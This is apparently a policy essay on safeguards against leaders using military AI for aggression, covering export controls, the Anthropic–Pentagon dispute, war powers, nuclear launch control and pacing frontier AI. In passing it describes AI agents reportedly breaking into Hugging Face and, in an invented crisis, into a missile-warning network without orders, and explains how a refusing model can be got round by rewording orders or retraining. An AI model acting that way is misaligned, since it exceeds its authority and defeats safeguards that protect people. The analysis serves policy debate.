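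Even with better data, an assessor couldn't attribute a fixed proportion of the danger to leaders and the rest to structure, because each can increase the effect of the other. Suppose the yearly chance of a major war is 1 percent with a cautious leader and no race, 2 percent with either a reckless leader or a race, and 8 percent with both. Starting from 8 percent, replacing the reckless leader with a cautious one would remove three quarters of the risk, and so would ending the race, so the two shares add up to 150 percent. An assessor can still estimate how far the risk would fall if a particular leader left office, provided the estimate states whether the race would continue without him.

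## Choosing safeguards that fit the assessment

Few of the people who worry about a leader can remove him from office, but they may be able to influence which military AI he can get, who can refuse his orders, what he has agreed with other states, or whether someone like him reaches office. Which of these safeguards is worth the effort depends on the source of the risk identified in the assessment.

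The hypothetical former rebel has an 18 percent yearly chance of starting a conflict but little usable AI. If imports raised the chance that AI does a substantial part of his military work from 20 to 70 percent, his yearly chance of AI-enabled aggression or coercion would rise from about 4 percent to about 13 percent. The best safeguard in his case is to control what sellers can export to him. Export controls would do almost nothing about the elected hawk, because the hawk's own country builds the technology.

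### Export controls

An export control requires companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further and backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

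Such controls can slow a rival that wants to train the largest models, but they do much less to limit cheap weapons. Western governments had been restricting sales of electronics to Russia for four years when investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

China, the other main supplier, proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to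 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Because of its open-source exemption, the draft would not affect the invented junta's chairman, whose staff use downloaded models. Controls in both countries could still matter for a buyer who needs a supplier's help, but a control by one supplier stops working once another is willing to sell. When the United States refused to sell armed drones to nearly everyone, many buyers went to China instead.

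### Limits set by suppliers

A company that hosts a model for a customer can write limits into the contract, watch for breaches and cut the customer off. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

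In February 2026 Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

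On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

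The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide what its armed forces may lawfully do. That argument is weaker when the leader has stopped obeying the law, but a supplier can't easily write a contract that applies only then.

Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented an attack on another state. Maven was reportedly running Claude when it helped choose targets in Iran, and neither limit covers targeting software whose output people approve. A government also needs only one willing supplier. If each of five companies independently had a 20 percent chance of accepting the government's terms, the chance that at least one accepted would be 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵).

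### Whether access should depend on regime type

If suppliers refused to sell military AI to personalist rulers, who are more likely than other leaders to start conflicts, the ban would probably still miss most of the leaders who start one. Suppose 40 of 190 leaders are personalist rulers, each with a 6.4 percent chance of starting a conflict in a given year, and the other 150 each have a 4 percent chance. In an average year, two or three personalist rulers and six other leaders would start a conflict, so even a perfectly enforced ban would affect only 30 percent of the leaders who start one. It would also miss the elected hawk, who had the highest expected harm in the worked assessments.

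A ban by regime type also depends on classifying regimes accurately, and the published classifications can be more than a decade out of date. The main advantage of such a ban is that a seller can't easily make an exception for a favoured customer, as it could if it judged each sale case by case.

On balance, the buyer's regime type justifies examining a sale more closely, but it is a weak basis for approving or refusing it. The buyer's territorial disputes and the product itself matter at least as much. Software that helps shoot down incoming missiles is safer to sell than software that selects targets, although good air defences can also make a ruler feel safe enough to attack.

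The buyer's government may also change after the sale. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran under the Shah. The revolutionary government inherited them in 1979 and flew them against Iraq for years, even though the United States had stopped sending spare parts. If a buyer has a 3 percent chance each year of becoming a personalist regime, the chance over a ten-year contract is 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

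A supplier that hosts the model can license it for one year at a time and agree with the buyer beforehand on what would end the licence. The grounds could include a leader taking personal command of the security forces or cancelling an election. This arrangement doesn't work for software the buyer already holds. It also gives the seller's government power over the buyer, since an aggressive leader in the supplying country could threaten to switch off a neighbour's air defences. Allies who notice this have a reason to build their own systems or buy elsewhere.

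### Legislative approval of force

People who can punish a leader seem to restrain him, but voters and legislators can often act only after the fighting has started. Requiring a vote before an attack would give them a chance to prevent it.

The American rule is much weaker. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over Richard Nixon's veto. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it. The limit extends to 90 days if the troops need longer to withdraw safely.

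Presidents have sent Congress well over a hundred reports under the War Powers Resolution, but only one cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock. Gerald Ford sent it in 1975, after the operation to rescue the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* was already over. Bill Clinton bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999, treating a vote to fund the campaign as approval. Congress can order a president to stop, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 it has needed a resolution that the president can veto. Trump vetoed one on Yemen in 2019 and one on Iran in 2020, and both times the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

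The Libyan campaign of 2011 is probably the most important precedent for AI. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out, Barack Obama's administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because no American ground troops were involved and American forces faced little risk of casualties. On that reasoning, the limit might never apply to an attack by machines alone. AI also lets a president do more within the 60 days. American forces had struck thousands of targets in Iran with three weeks still left.

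A legislature can stop an attack if the leader accepts its decision. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against joining American strikes on Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, gave up the plan. But no law required him to hold the vote, and Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without holding one.

A stronger law would require approval before an attack and define hostilities by the damage done to the target, including damage from autonomous weapons and cyber attacks. Even a small effect on the elected hawk would be valuable. In the worked example, cutting her chance of starting a conflict by a tenth would prevent about 170 expected deaths a year, roughly five times the total expected from the former rebel. The law would still need an exception for self-defence, which nearly every attacker claims, and it would not help if the legislators wanted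 the war.

### Human approval of strikes

Governments can also require a person to make or supervise the decision to use a weapon. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

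Human approval can become a formality when the software is fast. If a cell of 20 people had to check 5,000 targets in a 12-hour day, each target would get less than three minutes of one person's attention. A person apparently made the final decision to strike the site in Minab that turned out to be a girls' school. A useful rule would set a minimum review time, require that reviewers be told how old the intelligence is, and protect anyone who rejects a target.

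Even a good rule of this kind mainly prevents mistakes. A leader can still start an unjustified war and have officers chosen for their loyalty review each strike carefully.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A leader who replaces officers with machines also gets rid of people who might refuse orders. Developers could try to build refusal into the AI. Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

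A rule against helping with aggression is harder to specify than a rule against helping with a coup. Armies can have lawful reasons to attack, and an AI system would usually depend on the leader's staff for the facts about who had threatened whom. A rule against any use of force would make the system useless for defence, so few governments would buy it.

A leader's staff can also reword a refused order and try again more easily with an AI system than with a human officer. If a system refuses an unlawful order 95 percent of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 independent attempts is 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A real system's refusals would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But engineers can also retrain a model to comply or remove the refusals from a downloaded one, whereas an officer who refuses might warn colleagues or talk to a journalist.

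The September ruling against Anthropic adds a legal obstacle to built-in refusals in the United States, because the court accepted the fear of them as a ground for excluding a supplier. The safeguard would be more secure if a legislature required it in military contracts. Refusals could then be based on the law instead of the supplier's preferences, and anyone who removed them would at least have to break a public rule.

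### Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and crisis communication

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, its review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the blocking of formal negotiations to Russia alone.

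A group of experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support or are open to a binding agreement. Those states could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several of Russia's neighbours announced that they were leaving it after Russia invaded Ukraine. States seem to keep to such bans longest when they don't expect to need the weapon.

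A treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would also leave out most of the AI-enabled aggression seen so far, because it would not cover systems like Maven.

A commitment to keep nuclear launches under human control is narrower and has more support from the big powers. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If leaders kept to that, it would rule out the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz tested and prevent a launch caused only by a software error. It would not restrain a leader who wanted to launch. Outsiders also have no obvious way to check that leaders are complying, since the person at the console may simply follow the software's recommendation.

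Crisis communication has progressed further. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

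If AI agents had broken into the missile-warning network without orders in the invented blockade crisis, the channel could have helped by letting the hawk's government report the incident itself and share its logs before the party leader acted. It would have helped much less if the party leader wanted the island anyway.

A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That refusal is a good reason for the two sides to use the channel routinely, as *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends.

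### Screening candidates for dark traits

The remaining option is to influence who reaches office. Althaus and Baumann propose developing hard-to-fake measures of malevolent traits, which institutions could use to screen candidates for very powerful positions. The American military offers a partial precedent. It screens people who work with nuclear weapons for reliability, including their mental health, but the president, who alone can order a launch, goes through no such check.

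Current ways of assessing leaders are too weak to guide the choice of safeguards. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, though they were judging him from a distance. Goldwater won a libel case, and the American Psychiatric Association now forbids its members to give professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined.

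Even an excellent test for psychopathy would produce mostly false alarms, as profiles of leaders do. If 2 percent of candidates are psychopaths, and a test flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else, three quarters of the people it excludes will not be psychopaths. Not all of the psychopaths it excludes would have started a war, either.

Whoever ran the test could also use it against rivals. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and had them confined in hospitals. A ruler who controlled the examiners would make sure that he passed and his opponents failed. A compulsory test is therefore likely to do harm in the countries that most need protection from malevolent leaders.

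Such tests may be more useful for screening the people who build and run military AI. Employers already run background checks for these jobs, and wrongly rejecting one applicant does less harm than depriving voters of a candidate. Independent courts and fixed terms limit the damage a head of government can do, without anyone having to identify the dangerous person beforehand.

### Testing and delay

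People who worry mainly about misaligned AI recommend controlling how companies develop it. Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He then outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, let government agencies or licensed organizations test the models, and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could stop companies from releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or even from training it internally.

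He also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the proposed period falls well short of that unless an agency lengthens it.

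Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, which he considers optimistic, 14 days each would total 12 weeks. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, none of the November proposals is law, and they have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

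These proposals would do little to stop a leader from using AI that already works, but outside testing could help if testers looked for hidden loyalties as well as dangerous abilities. The power to block models carries more risk, because an aggressive president could use it to punish companies that refused military work and favour those that obeyed. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the finding of retaliation in California suggests that the process would also need protection from the president.

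### Measures that help or conflict

| Measure | Aggressive leaders | Structural pressures | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of military AI | Helps if the leader can't choose the testers | Helps if rivals can trust the results | Helps |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rules out automated threats, but not a deliberate launch | Gives governments time in a crisis | Helps |
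| Crisis communication | Helps little if the leader wants a fight | Helps | Helps to explain accidents |
| Chip controls on a rival | Limit what the rival's leader can do | May make the rival fear domination | May buy time for safety work |
| More obedient AI | Removes people who could refuse | Little effect | Helps |
| Racing to stay ahead | Helps if the rival's leader would be worse | Hurts | Hurts |

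Independent testing and human control of nuclear launch are the safest choices for someone who can't decide between the three accounts, because each gives some protection under all of them. Apart from racing, the accounts conflict most clearly over making AI more obedient, which is a better idea where someone can restrain the government that gives the orders.

### Racing to keep AI from autocrats

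The best argument for racing is that AI might give its first owner a decisive and lasting advantage. If it does, a state that holds back only affects who gets that advantage. An elected leader who had it would still face courts, a legislature and an election, whereas a personalist ruler could use it abroad and also replace the subordinates who might have restrained him, perhaps permanently.

Amodei has said that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants American companies to slow down while chip controls hold China back. He and Mowshowitz both think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

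The case against racing is that a democracy's victory would be less reassuring than it sounds. Weeks found that machine regimes start no more conflicts than democracies, and China may still be a machine regime. The clearest case of AI-enabled aggression so far came from two elected governments. A decisive advantage could also free an elected leader from the people who restrain him, or tempt someone else to seize that advantage. Amodei himself ranks AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk.

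Racing would increase the other dangers by giving the rival a reason to strike early and both sides a reason to cut safety testing. If the winner lost control of its AI, its form of government would hardly matter.

Invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose racing brings a 20 percent chance of losing control of AI and a 30 percent chance that an autocratic rival gets a decisive advantage first, while going slower makes those chances 10 percent and 50 percent. If the rival's victory would be *h* times as bad as losing control, the expected harm is 20 + 30*h* with a race and 10 + 50*h* without one. Racing is better only if *h* is above 0.5. Someone who equates losing control with human extinction will probably put *h* below that, and someone who expects the rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny may put it higher.

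The United States also has options besides racing or giving up the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China could last. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but has more faith in what the United States could achieve alone.

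Lifland's plan depends on Beijing accepting limits that each side could verify. The September summit is only weak evidence that it might, because the two governments agreed to talk about AI and report incidents but not to slow anything down.
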